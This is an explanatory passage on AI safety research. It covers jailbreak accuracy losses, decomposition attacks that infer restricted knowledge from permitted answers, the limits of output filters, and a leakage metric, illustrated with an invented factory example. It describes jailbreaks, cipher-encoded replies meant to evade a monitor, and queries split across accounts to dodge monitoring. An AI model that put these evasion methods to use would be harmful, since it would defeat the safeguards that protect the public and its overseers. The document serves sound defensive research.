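Zhu and colleagues worded every question in ten ways. Some versions asked for the answer immediately, while others asked the model to explain its reasoning first or to criticise its own answer. For each combination of model, test and jailbreak, they reported the accuracy of the best version, because a determined attacker would also try different wordings and no single wording worked everywhere. None of the ten was best in more than 20.2% of the 840 combinations. Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer directly, while the strongest models gained more from longer instructions.

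They also took the best of ten for the plain questions, so the comparison is not one-sided. Using the best scores still probably makes the tax look smaller, because wording matters more when a disguised question is hard for the model. Suppose the ten versions score between 78% and 82% on plain questions and between 45% and 65% on jailbroken ones. The best scores give a loss of (82 − 65)/82, or 21%, while the midpoints, 80% and 55%, give 31%.

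The researchers also picked the best version using the same questions on which they reported its score, so some versions may have won by luck. An attacker with a forbidden question has no answer key for picking the best version, although she could practise on harmless questions first. A developer who wants to know how much a skilled attacker could get is safer overestimating it than underestimating it.

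The multiple-choice format may also help the model. In the two-step versions, the model first reasoned about the disguised question and then received the four answer options in plain text. Someone trying to learn a dangerous procedure has no such options to send and must get the model to produce the whole answer.

### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks seem to interfere more with reasoning than with recall. To estimate how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy on plain questions rose when the models could reason before answering. It rose by about 1 percentage point on WMDP's biology questions and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss in accuracy under jailbreaks was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

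The researchers call this pattern suggestive because there are only five tests, which also differ in subject and length. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort fits the pattern only loosely, because it lost far more on the cloning test than on GPQA Diamond.

In a preliminary experiment, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, whereas Opus 4.6 had lost between 8% and 15% on the question-and-answer tests. The researchers tried to keep the model working in cipher throughout so that a monitor could not read along, but it kept reverting to plain text. A better-adapted attack might therefore lower the score less, so the 40% figure is rough.

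### How far the tax has fallen

The 92% from 2025 and the 7.7% from 2026 can't be compared directly, because the first is the worst result for any attack and the second is an average over 28. The 2026 study also left out PAIR and TAP, a similar attack that uses a second model, which were among the most damaging attacks in 2025. It therefore doesn't show how much they would reduce Opus 4.6's accuracy. The comparison between models within the 2026 study is better evidence, since they faced the same jailbreaks and the stronger models lost less accuracy under almost all of them.

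All of that evidence comes from Claude models and from Anthropic, the company that develops them. The result is unflattering to Anthropic, because it removes a reason to think a jailbroken Claude would be of little use. But the researchers withheld the full text of the jailbreaks to prevent misuse, so outsiders would find the study hard to repeat. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters, so the average is a poor guide to what an attacker could get from the deployed system.

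Even so, poor answers from a weaker model do not show that a stronger one is safe. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did better with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without one. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on a loss of ability under jailbreaks to argue that a model is safe, unless they have tested that model, jailbreak and task.

Tests on harmless questions, such as those about ordinary biology, can't show whether answers to hazardous ones are correct, because a model may give false answers only to requests it detects as dangerous. If so, attackers will learn less than these scores suggest. Nikolić and colleagues propose that developers give researchers access to versions without safeguards, to compare with jailbroken versions on harmful tasks whose results can be checked, for example in cybersecurity.

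## How can permitted answers give away restricted knowledge?

The user who worked out the location of the Varley factory did it from permitted answers about barges and canals. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al.) calls this kind of attacker an inferential adversary, and calls a jailbreaker, who gets the model to give a forbidden answer, a security adversary.

### Two kinds of attacker

A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. For each input q, there is a set T_q of forbidden outputs, and the attacker's score for a reply a is

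s(q, a) = 1 if a is in T_q, and 0 otherwise.

The model is secure if the score is 0 for every possible input and reply. This definition covers jailbreaks as well as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email, to make it carry out a task.

An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question. She starts with some belief about the answer, asks the model up to k questions, and updates that belief based on all the replies. Her score depends on how much her belief in the restricted answer has risen, which IIL measures.

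Suppose a tester asks the Varley model 50 questions about the archive, using every known jailbreak, and the model refuses every time, so the ASR is zero. A user who thinks the second factory is equally likely to be in any of the four towns then asks about old job notices, which are public. The model describes one for a porter at the factory's railway siding. Of the four towns, only Ostby and Pellin have a railway, so the probability she gives Ostby rises from 25% to 50%. In a separate conversation, she asks about old weather reports and learns that a flood once closed the factory. Only Ostby and Thorne have ever flooded, so the factory must be in Ostby. A filter that blocks any reply naming the factory's town would have allowed both answers.

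Some jailbreaks also use several messages. They may lead the model gradually from harmless requests to a forbidden one, or have it assemble a forbidden text from fragments. Glukhov and colleagues count these as security attacks because they still end in a forbidden output, which a filter could catch. A user who infers restricted knowledge from permitted answers never needs a forbidden output and can ask each question in a new conversation.

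### Filtering by meaning and by form

Four of the same researchers had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that filters cannot guarantee safety. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) presents a revised version of the argument. Both papers call filtering by meaning "semantic censorship" and filtering by form "syntactic censorship".

Their first argument against semantic censorship concerns computer programs. Models can write programs, so a provider may want a filter that blocks harmful ones. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the limits of computation, rules out a perfect filter of this kind. According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

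The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also implies only that every filter will fail on some programs, which attackers may never find. The researchers cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too, especially when programmers try to disguise what their code does.

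The second argument does cover real models, whose replies have a limited length. Its premise is that a coded message means the same as the original to anyone who knows the code. So if a reply x is forbidden, its coded version g(x) must also be forbidden when the user can decode it.

Suppose a filter permits the sentence "Kettles need descaling" and forbids the sentence "The factory was in Ostby". Some code turns the second sentence into the first. If the user has told the model to use that code, the remark about descaling reveals the town. The filter checks only the remark and cannot detect whether the user has a code for it, so it has to block the remark to be safe. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted sentence, so the filter has to block everything or let everything through. In the notation of the two papers, the set of permitted texts P must be either empty or equal to Σⁿ,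 the set of all texts up to length n.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that models might not be able to do this, but expected tools for running programs to help. The assumption has since become more realistic, at least for simple codes. Zhu and colleagues found that the stronger Claude models could read ciphers that a weaker one could not.

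The proof also assumes that the filter checks only the reply. Filters that also check the question, such as Anthropic's later classifiers, might detect the instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters, and they did not consider methods that examine a model's internal activity. They doubt that either approach could provide a guarantee.

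Many providers would settle for less than a guarantee. The proof treats a reply as forbidden if it could carry a forbidden meaning to some user, however unlikely that is. It doesn't estimate how often real filters fail, so a filter could still stop nearly every attack people try. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used assumptions from cryptography to prove related limits on filters for prompts and outputs. They concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way.

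Filtering by form avoids the difficulty of judging meaning. A program can quickly check a reply for forbidden words, but a misspelled word can get past it and still be understood. A stricter method permits only replies that fit templates the provider has approved. An email assistant might have one template for reporting that somebody wants a meeting, with blanks for the name and time. Since the number of templates is limited, the provider can check them all in advance. If users also had to choose their requests from a fixed list, a table of questions and answers could replace the model. Glukhov and colleagues admit that such a table would be far less useful.

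Restricting a model's replies may not stop it from revealing restricted knowledge if users can phrase their own requests. A model with only two permitted replies can in principle reveal information one binary digit at a time, if it follows the user's instructions about which reply stands for 0 and which for 1. Two digits, for example, are enough to identify one of four towns.

### Combining the pieces

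Another argument in the two papers applies to filtering by meaning and by form alike. The researchers write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the structure that joins the pieces together. They call a set of requests for such pieces a mosaic prompt. One of their examples is malicious software whose separate functions also occur in ordinary programs. A filter that reads one conversation at a time sees a single function and has no way of knowing what the user will combine it with. The user can also spread her requests over several accounts, or over models from different companies.

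Glukhov and colleagues mention that Isaac Asimov used a similar idea in his fiction. His robots must not harm people, but several of them each perform a task that seems innocent to them, and together they poison somebody.

Being able to build a forbidden text from permitted pieces does not show that a user has learned anything. Taken literally, the argument would apply to every text, because all texts are combinations of letters and no provider can forbid letters. But a user who can put the letters of "Ostby" in the right order to answer the question must already know the answer. Glukhov and colleagues raise this point themselves and say that an attacker needs to know both the structure and which pieces to request.

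The job notice and the flood are different, because the user did not know the answer when she asked about them, and each reply ruled out two towns. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* measures how much the user's belief in the answer increases, so a user who is already certain of it scores zero however many pieces she collects.

### The precedent in data privacy

Organisations that publish medical records or census data faced a similar problem long before chatbots existed. At first, they tried to protect people by removing names and addresses. But someone may still be able to identify a person by matching their postcode, sex and date of birth to a public list such as the voter register.

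One response was k-anonymity, in which the publisher makes details such as age and postcode less precise until each record shares them with at least k − 1 others. Anyone looking for a particular person then finds at least k possible records.

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) showed how this protection can fail when two organisations publish data about the same person. In its invented example, Alice's employer knows that she is 28, what her postcode is, and that she has visited two hospitals in the same city. Four records in the first hospital's table could be hers, and they list AIDS, heart disease and viral infection. Six records in the second hospital's table could be hers, and they list AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis. Each hospital had followed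 its anonymity rule, just as the Varley model followed its rules when it described the job notice and the flood.

The researchers also tried this kind of attack on two census databases. It revealed sensitive information protected by k-anonymity and by two later variants that also control how sensitive values are spread within each group. They do not consider this a flaw in the methods, whose designers did not intend them for cases where other organisations publish overlapping data. Similarly, a filter that checks individual replies may do that job well and still miss what the replies reveal together.

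Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, takes a different approach. The publisher adds random noise to the results so that no single person's record can affect them much. In the standard definition, a method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if

P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ R]

for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results R. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including Alice's record can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely.

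The definition also lets publishers add up the risk from several releases. If both hospitals publish results with an ε of 0.1, the total for Alice is at most 0.2, and the limit rises to about 22%. Ganta and colleagues explain that the protection holds whatever else an attacker knows, so each hospital can design its release without keeping track of the other's.

Differential privacy led people to ask how much a data release reveals, instead of only whether it identifies anybody. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says the technology "quantifies privacy risk to individuals". Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it, but NIST warns that a lack of standards can make it hard to use well.

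Glukhov and colleagues want AI safety to go through a similar change, and they propose a limit on the total amount that a user's exchanges with a model may be expected to leak. The comparison is imperfect. A medical researcher wants to know about patients in general, so noise that hides Alice's record may have little effect on the research. A language model's honest users often want accurate answers about the very facts that reveal the forbidden one. If the Varley model gave random answers about canals, it would protect the factory's location but mislead anybody studying canals.

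### Pieces that are freely available

One objection is that a model gives away very little if its users could find the pieces elsewhere. If the job notice and the weather report are both in the town library, a patient reader could identify Ostby without the model. This is a good reason to measure misuse uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. A test that counts everything the user knows at the end would wrongly include what she learned in the library.

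But when some pieces are public, the remaining ones can reveal more. In the privacy example, an attacker could identify people because the voter register was public. If every map shows which towns have a railway, the job notice alone rules out two of the towns. A provider therefore cannot judge the notice without considering what else users can find.

Even when all the pieces are public, someone still has to find the relevant ones among thousands of others. A model that picks them out and explains why they matter may save the user a lot of work. How important this help is depends on the user and the task, so it cannot be determined from the argument about composition.

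### The expertise to put them together

Another objection is that people who know which questions to ask often need the least help. A novice may not realise that a railway siding could identify the factory, and correct facts are useless to someone who cannot see how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this may sometimes make their attack impractical.

The user may be able to get the structure from the model as well. Glukhov and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and it seems plausible, because a general question about how historians locate lost factories is harmless. A second model can also supply some of the expertise. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, a small model broke each forbidden question into simpler ones, put them to a much larger model and combined the replies. In some cases, this corrected the small model's answer, and a user would not have had to plan the questions.

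The same experiments show where the method fails. Sometimes the small model asked about part of a computer program without including the program, so the larger model could not answer. In another case, the forbidden question asked for a single figure, and the small model repeated the question. Glukhov and colleagues think such a question probably has no useful simpler parts, because the answer is a fact that nobody could work out by reasoning.

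Better models may avoid the first kind of failure, but the second is a limit on inference itself. If the Varley archive contained the combination of the office safe, no amount of information about barges or floods would reveal it. The factory's location is easier to infer because it is connected to many other facts and the user has only four towns to choose from. Restricted explanations and causes are probably easier to infer than arbitrary names and numbers.

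Even a correct inference may not be enough for tasks that require practical skill, such as laboratory work, so only studies with people can show whether the knowledge helps them in practice.

### The cost of refusing harmless questions

If a provider tried to prevent every such inference, it would have to refuse many harmless questions. The Varley model would have to stop discussing railways, floods and canals, which would make it less useful to historians and barely improve safety. In subjects like biology and computer security, such refusals would do much more harm, because students and professionals need much of the same knowledge that an attacker could misuse.

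Glukhov and colleagues agree, and prove that limiting leakage also limits what honest users can learn. How much a user loses depends on how closely the question is connected to the restricted answer. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle may lose nothing, while someone who asks about the region's railways may lose most of the answer.

A provider could refuse only the pieces that matter most, such as the job notice, and still answer questions about railways, but it would have to foresee the inference. A user could combine 1,000 permitted facts into 499,500 different pairs or more than 166 million groups of three, and the provider would also have to consider what each user already knows.

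These drawbacks are a reason to avoid blanket refusal, but not to leave the leakage unmeasured. A provider that knows how much its model reveals may reasonably decide that the benefit to ordinary users is worth the risk. It can also use defences other than refusal. Glukhov and colleagues recommended access controls and user monitoring, both borrowed from computer security. With access controls, the Varley model could describe the job notice only to approved researchers. With monitoring, the provider could notice that one account keeps asking about the surroundings of the same factory.

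Monitoring works less well when a user spreads questions over several accounts, and a provider cannot see what she asks another company's model. Testing each model separately has a similar weakness. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that models judged safe on their own may be unsafe when used together.

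## How is leaked knowledge measured?

To measure how much a censored model leaks through permitted answers, a tester has to compare what someone knows before and after consulting it. Glukhov and colleagues replace the person with a second language model, which answers a multiple-choice question, consults the censored model, and then answers the question again.

Using a language model to ask the questions makes it easy to measure how strongly the asker favours each answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the tester can tell it to reply with a single letter and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The tester needs these probabilities only from the asking model, so the censored model can be a commercial chatbot that returns only text.

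### From beliefs to a score

The user's belief in the correct answer is p_before at the start and p_after at the end. Comparing accuracy at the two points can miss what the user learned, because accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the favourite. If a user starts out leaning slightly towards the correct answer, Ostby, at 26%, and ends up 95% sure of it, she has learned nearly everything there was to learn, but her accuracy is the same as before.

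A finer measure starts from cross-entropy, a standard penalty for forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that turned out to be true pays −ln p, which is zero for certainty and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The exchange with the censored model reduces this penalty by

(−ln p_before) − (−ln p_after) = ln(p_after / p_before).

This log ratio registers every change in confidence, but it depends only on how many times larger the belief has become. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores ln 9, or 2.20, and so does a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. In the first case the user has all but learned the answer. In the second she still thinks it is almost certainly wrong. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the final belief, which gives the formula for impermissible information leakage:

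IIL = p_after × ln(p_after / p_before).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The table gives some worked cases.

| Belief before | Belief after | Log ratio | IIL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −0.22 |

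The highest possible score is ln(1/p_before), which a user reaches by becoming certain of the right answer. A user who starts out giving the right answer a 25% probability can score up to 1.39 nats, while one who starts at 90% can score only 0.11. An asking model that already assigns high probability to most of the right answers will therefore show little leakage, however much restricted knowledge the censored model's replies contain. An asking model that starts out nearly certain of a wrong answer can score very highly (up to 6.91 nats if it gave the right answer a 0.1% probability), and a few such questions can dominate an average.

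Scores for successive steps do not add up to the score for the whole. In the factory example, the job notice raises the user's belief in Ostby from 25% to 50%, which scores 0.35, and the flood raises it from 50% to 100%, which scores 0.69. The sum is 1.04, but the full rise from 25% to 100% scores 1.39. A tester should therefore score each conversation, or set of conversations, from beginning to end.

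### Misled askers

False answers barely lower the score. If the censored model persuades the user that the factory was in Carrow, her belief in Ostby falls towards zero and the log ratio falls towards minus infinity, but multiplying by p_after brings the score back towards zero. The lowest possible score is −p_before/e, where e is about 2.718. For a user who starts at 25%, this is −0.09, reached when her belief falls to about 9%. If it falls further, to 0.1%, the score is only −0.006. In an average, one leak that raises belief from 25% to 90% outweighs twelve false answers that each get the lowest possible score from the same start.

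This is partly deliberate. Glukhov and colleagues could have added up the same expression for all four towns, which would give a standard measure of how far beliefs have moved in any direction. But a user who became certain of Carrow would then score 1.39, as much as one who became certain of Ostby. The provider has no reason to count a false belief as a leak, so the formula includes only the restricted answer. That is a good argument against scoring misdirection as leakage, but a weaker one for nearly ignoring it, because an attacker misled on nine questions out of ten does not know which of her ten answers to trust.

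The formula can also give a positive score when nothing has leaked. Suppose the Varley model names one of the four towns at random and a credulous user believes it completely. A quarter of the time she becomes certain of Ostby and scores 1.39. Otherwise she scores 0, so her average is 0.35 nats, even though the replies contained no information about the factory. A user who knew they were random would have stayed at 25% and scored 0. An average above zero is therefore not enough to show that the censored model gave anything away. Running the same asking model with random or irrelevant replies would provide a useful comparison.

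A low score can also mislead, because it may only reflect poor questions from the asking model. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) addresses this for a related problem, in which a secret in a model's context leaks through harmless-looking output. The paper defines the best possible attacker, who first learns how the output changes with the secret by querying a public copy of the model on sample texts with and without the secret property. A tester has no comparable way to practise on a fact that a model learned in training, because there is usually only one version of the model and one version of the fact.

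### The 2024 experiment

For their own test, Glukhov and colleagues took questions from WMDP, whose four-option format suits the score. WMDP leaves out openly sensitive questions, so they used two guard models, small language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, to find questions that a safeguard might still block. They kept the questions that either model flagged, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. They treated the correct answer to each question as restricted knowledge.

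The four censored models were Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (72 billion weights) and two versions of Llama with additional defences. One of these versions was trained with DeRTa, a stronger form of refusal training, and the other had undergone unlearning. The asking models were three much smaller open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo). All these models date from 2024. Three filters checked every message to the censored model, and two of them also checked the message together with the reply. If any filter flagged a problem, the asking model received nothing.

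The asking model could exchange at most six messages with the censored model per question. The researchers skipped questions on which the asking model was already about 97% sure of one option, and ran every model at a temperature of zero.

The researchers compared two attacks. In what they call a decomposition attack, the asking model put simpler questions to the censored model in separate conversations. In the other, it used the PAIR jailbreak to try to get an answer to the forbidden question itself. After each attack, the asking model read what it had collected and answered the multiple-choice question again, so the researchers could score both attacks the same way.

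Despite the filters, both attacks raised the asking models' belief in the correct answers, and the separate questions raised it more. The separate questions also triggered the filters less often and took less time, partly because the asking model often had enough information before using all six exchanges.

The researchers also measured what share of an asking model's initially wrong answers became right after the attack. The separate questions again did better than PAIR on this measure, which ignores answers that went from right to wrong. Random guessing also scores high on it, because a model that dropped its first answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time.

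On one biology question, Mistral 7B first assigned a probability of 84% to a wrong option and 10% to the correct one. The probability of the correct option rose to 98.5% after the separate questions, an IIL of 2.25 nats, and to 80% after PAIR, an IIL of 1.66 nats. The reply PAIR obtained had passed the filters and looked harmless, and Mistral had to infer the answer from it. A jailbreak can therefore also work by inference, which makes the two attacks less distinct in practice than the definitions of the two kinds of adversary suggest.

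### The published averages

The final paper, which Glukhov and colleagues presented at a conference in April 2025, gives its average scores only in charts. An earlier version, from October 2024, has a table for a smaller experiment with 35 biology questions, 64 chemistry questions, two asking models and one censored model, the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Glukhov and colleagues ran the decomposition attack five times on each question, at a temperature of 0.8. The table gives the average IIL in nats with its standard error, and the average number of times a filter flagged something during an attack.

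| Asking model | Attack | Biology | Chemistry | Flags (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Separate questions | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate questions | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

If every question had started at 25%, an average of 0.95 would correspond to a rise to about 81%, and an average of 0.28 to about 46%. In biology, the separate questions drew out roughly twice as much knowledge as PAIR. In chemistry, the difference was clear for Llama (p = 0.0004), but for Mistral it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.317).

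The two models began with different beliefs, and a model that starts further from the truth can gain more, so Mistral's higher scores do not show that it asks better questions. Glukhov and colleagues give the same warning about the final experiment, in which Mistral 7B again generally scored highest.

The comparison also puts PAIR at a disadvantage. Glukhov and colleagues chose questions because guard models flagged them, then used the same guard models as filters. A jailbreak has to get something close to the flagged question past those filters and still receive a precise answer, and the researchers describe these as opposing goals. PAIR was also one of the jailbreaks that most damaged a model's answers in the experiments on the jailbreak tax. The result is good evidence that separate questions can get restricted answers out of a filtered model, but weak evidence that they do so better than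 jailbreaks in general.

In the final experiment, leakage was highest in biology. Glukhov and colleagues tried to explain the differences between subjects by the asking models' initial uncertainty. Greater uncertainty was associated with lower scores, and a regression on it predicted the average scores of the other subjects to within 0.04 but was off by 0.1 for biology. They suspect that missing program code lowered the scores in cybersecurity and that isolated facts lowered them in chemistry.

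### The unlearned model

The separate questions worked about as well against the unlearned Llama as against the ordinary one. How much we can conclude about unlearning from this depends on how much knowledge Llama had actually lost. The paper's appendix gives its accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Test | Ordinary Llama 3.1 70B | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82.4% | 76.0% |
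| WMDP biology | 81.9% | 44.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 56.2% | 29.9% |

In biology the model still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, so about a third of its measurable knowledge survived. The researchers used only biology and cybersecurity texts for the unlearning, which explains the small drop in chemistry. They also reused settings from a different model because they lacked the computing power to search for the best ones. More thorough unlearning might have reduced the leakage.

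Even so, accuracy fell a long way in biology and cybersecurity, and one would expect leakage to have fallen similarly if the asking models had been drawing on the deleted knowledge. The harmless facts that unlearning is meant to preserve may have been enough for them to work out the answers. Part of the gain may also have come from the procedure rather than the censored model, since an asking model that writes questions about a problem and then reconsiders it may do better than one that has to answer at once. Glukhov and colleagues could have checked this by having each asking model consult a copy of itself, but they did not include that control.

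### Newer models

The experiment relied on a large model having much more knowledge than a small one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that accuracy on WMDP's biology questions in the Llama 3 family ranged from around 55% for the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, to around 85% for the largest, with 405 billion.

Since then, the models that anyone can download have caught up with the censored models of 2024. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that three open models (Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder) answer between 83.2% and 86.4% of the same questions correctly, compared with 81.9% for the Llama that Glukhov and colleagues tried to extract knowledge from. An attacker who can run one of these open models would learn little from a censored model of 2024. If a tester repeated the experiment with one of them as the asking model, the IIL would be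 low mainly because the asking model could already answer the questions, and the tester could mistake the low IIL for good censorship.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication on newer censored models, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They object to using WMDP for this purpose because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions without refusing. Glukhov and colleagues had kept only questions that guard models flagged, but the censored model itself might not have refused them.

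Brown and colleagues used 50 harmful biology questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer. Their asking model, Qwen2.5-7B, did little better than guessing on its own. It could query the censored model up to twelve times per question. They compared asking separate questions with using four jailbreaks, including PAIR, and also tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further for the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

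| Censored model | Asked directly | PAIR | Best of the four jailbreaks | Separate questions | Separate questions, trained asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 62.7 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 64.7 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
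| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |

The advantage over PAIR that Glukhov and colleagues found holds for only four of these seven models. The untrained asking model beat the best of the four jailbreaks only on GPT-5, and the trained one also beat it on GPT-4o and o3. Jailbreaks did better on models with weaker safeguards, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly even when asked directly.

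GPT-5 refused almost every direct question and resisted the jailbreaks better than any other model in the table, yet the asking model still got about half of the answers right with its help. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the separate questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%, so their safeguards reduced the leakage without stopping it. If this pattern holds for later models, better defences against jailbreaks will make a low attack success rate an even less reliable measure of what a model reveals.

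Brown and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results cannot update the 2024 IIL averages. But they used much stronger censored models and a wider range of jailbreaks, so their results are better evidence of which attack works best. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found a similar effect with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The agents completed more harmful tasks when these were presented as a series of harmless-looking steps.

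### A limit on expected leakage

A test measures what one asking model learned from one set of conversations. Glukhov and colleagues propose that providers give a broader guarantee, which they call information censorship. The provider sets a limit, ε, on the leakage it will accept. Because a model's replies vary, the limit applies to the expected leakage, which is the average IIL over the possible replies, weighted by how likely each one is. A safeguard meets the guarantee if the expected leakage stays at or below ε whatever the user asks and whatever she believed beforehand.

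Checking every possible series of questions would be hopeless. As with differential privacy, the researchers therefore derive a limit for a series from the limit for a single exchange:

leakage over k exchanges ≤ k·ε + D.

D measures how much each reply depends on the earlier exchanges in ways the restricted answer doesn't explain. The proof adds one exchange at a time and shows that each adds at most ε, the most it could leak by itself, plus its dependence on the exchanges before it. D is zero if each reply follows from the true answer by a fixed rule, apart from random noise that the safeguard draws afresh each time.

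Leaks that look negligible in a single exchange can add up over many. An ε of 0.02 nats allows one exchange to raise a user's belief from 25% to about 27%. If D is zero, 50 exchanges can leak up to 50 × 0.02 = 1 nat, which is enough to raise that belief from 25% to about 83%.

The theorem covers only questions that the user fixes in advance. It does not cover the researchers' own attack, because the asking model could choose later questions based on earlier replies, as most people would.

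Another limitation is that the proof averages over the replies the user should expect given her beliefs, as if the factory could still be in any of the four towns. She expects the job notice to mention a railway with probability one half, so the expected leakage about Ostby is half of 0.35, or about 0.17 nats. The reply about the flood adds another 0.17. Both replies will point to Ostby with probability one quarter, so their combined expected leakage is a quarter of 1.39, or 0.35. The two expected leakages therefore add up as the theorem requires.

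But the factory was in Ostby and the model answers truthfully, so each reply scores 0.35 nats by itself and the two together score 1.39, twice the sum of their separate scores. A tester who measures 0.02 nats per exchange on actual replies therefore can't conclude that nobody will learn more than 1 nat from 50 exchanges.

### Withholding replies at random

To show that a safeguard of this kind is possible, Glukhov and colleagues adapted a technique that protects people who answer sensitive questions in surveys. With probability t the user receives the model's reply, and otherwise she receives a safe one, such as an empty message. If the safe reply reveals nothing, the expected leakage falls to t times its former value. The provider can therefore set

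t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any single exchange),

or t = 1 if that would come to more than 1.

If the worst possible exchange takes a user from 25% confidence to certainty, it leaks 1.39 nats. With ε at 0.02, t is 0.02/1.39, so the model may answer only 1.4% of the time. When it does answer, the user learns which town the factory was in. If she sends the same question 50 times, she has a 52% chance of getting at least one real reply. Her expected leakage is then 0.72 nats, which is within the limit of 1 nat, so the guarantee holds even though about half of such users learn the town. A provider that wants to prevent rare but complete leaks would need to limit the worst reply as well as the average.

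If an empty message is useless to ordinary users, the safeguard leaves them with a share t of the model's usefulness, here 1.4%. This loss applies only to the questions on which the provider uses the safeguard, but to use it selectively, the provider would again have to foresee which questions leak.

The limit on usefulness that Glukhov and colleagues proved holds for every safeguard that meets the guarantee. It measures usefulness by the information that a user gains:

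user's gain ≤ ε + H + W.

H is how uncertain the user would still be about her question if she already knew the restricted answer. W is how much the reply strengthens belief in answers that are not restricted, including wrong ones. The limit uses whichever restricted question and prior belief make H + W smallest.

Suppose a historian wants to know which county the second factory stood in. The town determines the county, so H is zero. Apart from W, she can gain no more than ε, even though she has no interest in the town. For a question about descaling kettles, H is large, so the limit allows a full answer but doesn't guarantee that a given safeguard will provide one.

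### Why a provider cannot readily calculate the limit

The guarantee is hard to use mainly because it covers every belief a user might start with. A reply that convinces a user of the right answer leaks ln(1/p_before) nats, where p_before is the probability the user gave that answer beforehand, and the leak has no maximum. It is 1.39 nats for a user who starts at 25% and 6.91 for one who starts at 0.1%, and the share of replies the model may give drops from 1.4% to 0.3%. If the provider includes users who think the right answer practically impossible, the share falls towards zero and the model never replies.

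The definition avoids this by covering only a chosen set of starting beliefs. The provider has to decide which beliefs to leave out, and the guarantee does not cover anyone who holds one of them. The provider must also allow for what else users know, such as which towns have a railway.

Leakage is also harder to measure for open questions. The restricted answer on a multiple-choice test is one of four options, but for an open question the provider would have to consider every text that counts as a restricted answer and how likely a user thinks each one is. Glukhov and colleagues do not calculate ε for any real model or test random withholding on one. Their experiment measures leakage to three particular asking models, and a more skilful asker could well extract more.

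Another measure, maximal leakage, might remove part of the problem, because calculating it requires knowing which secrets are possible but not how likely the user thinks each one is. Issa and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as an improvement on mutual information, the standard average on which expected IIL is modelled, and *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses it. The calculation also requires knowing how the model would reply under each possible secret. The provider could find this out for the Varley archive by training four models, each on a version that puts the factory in a different town, but nobody can do the same for the facts of biology.

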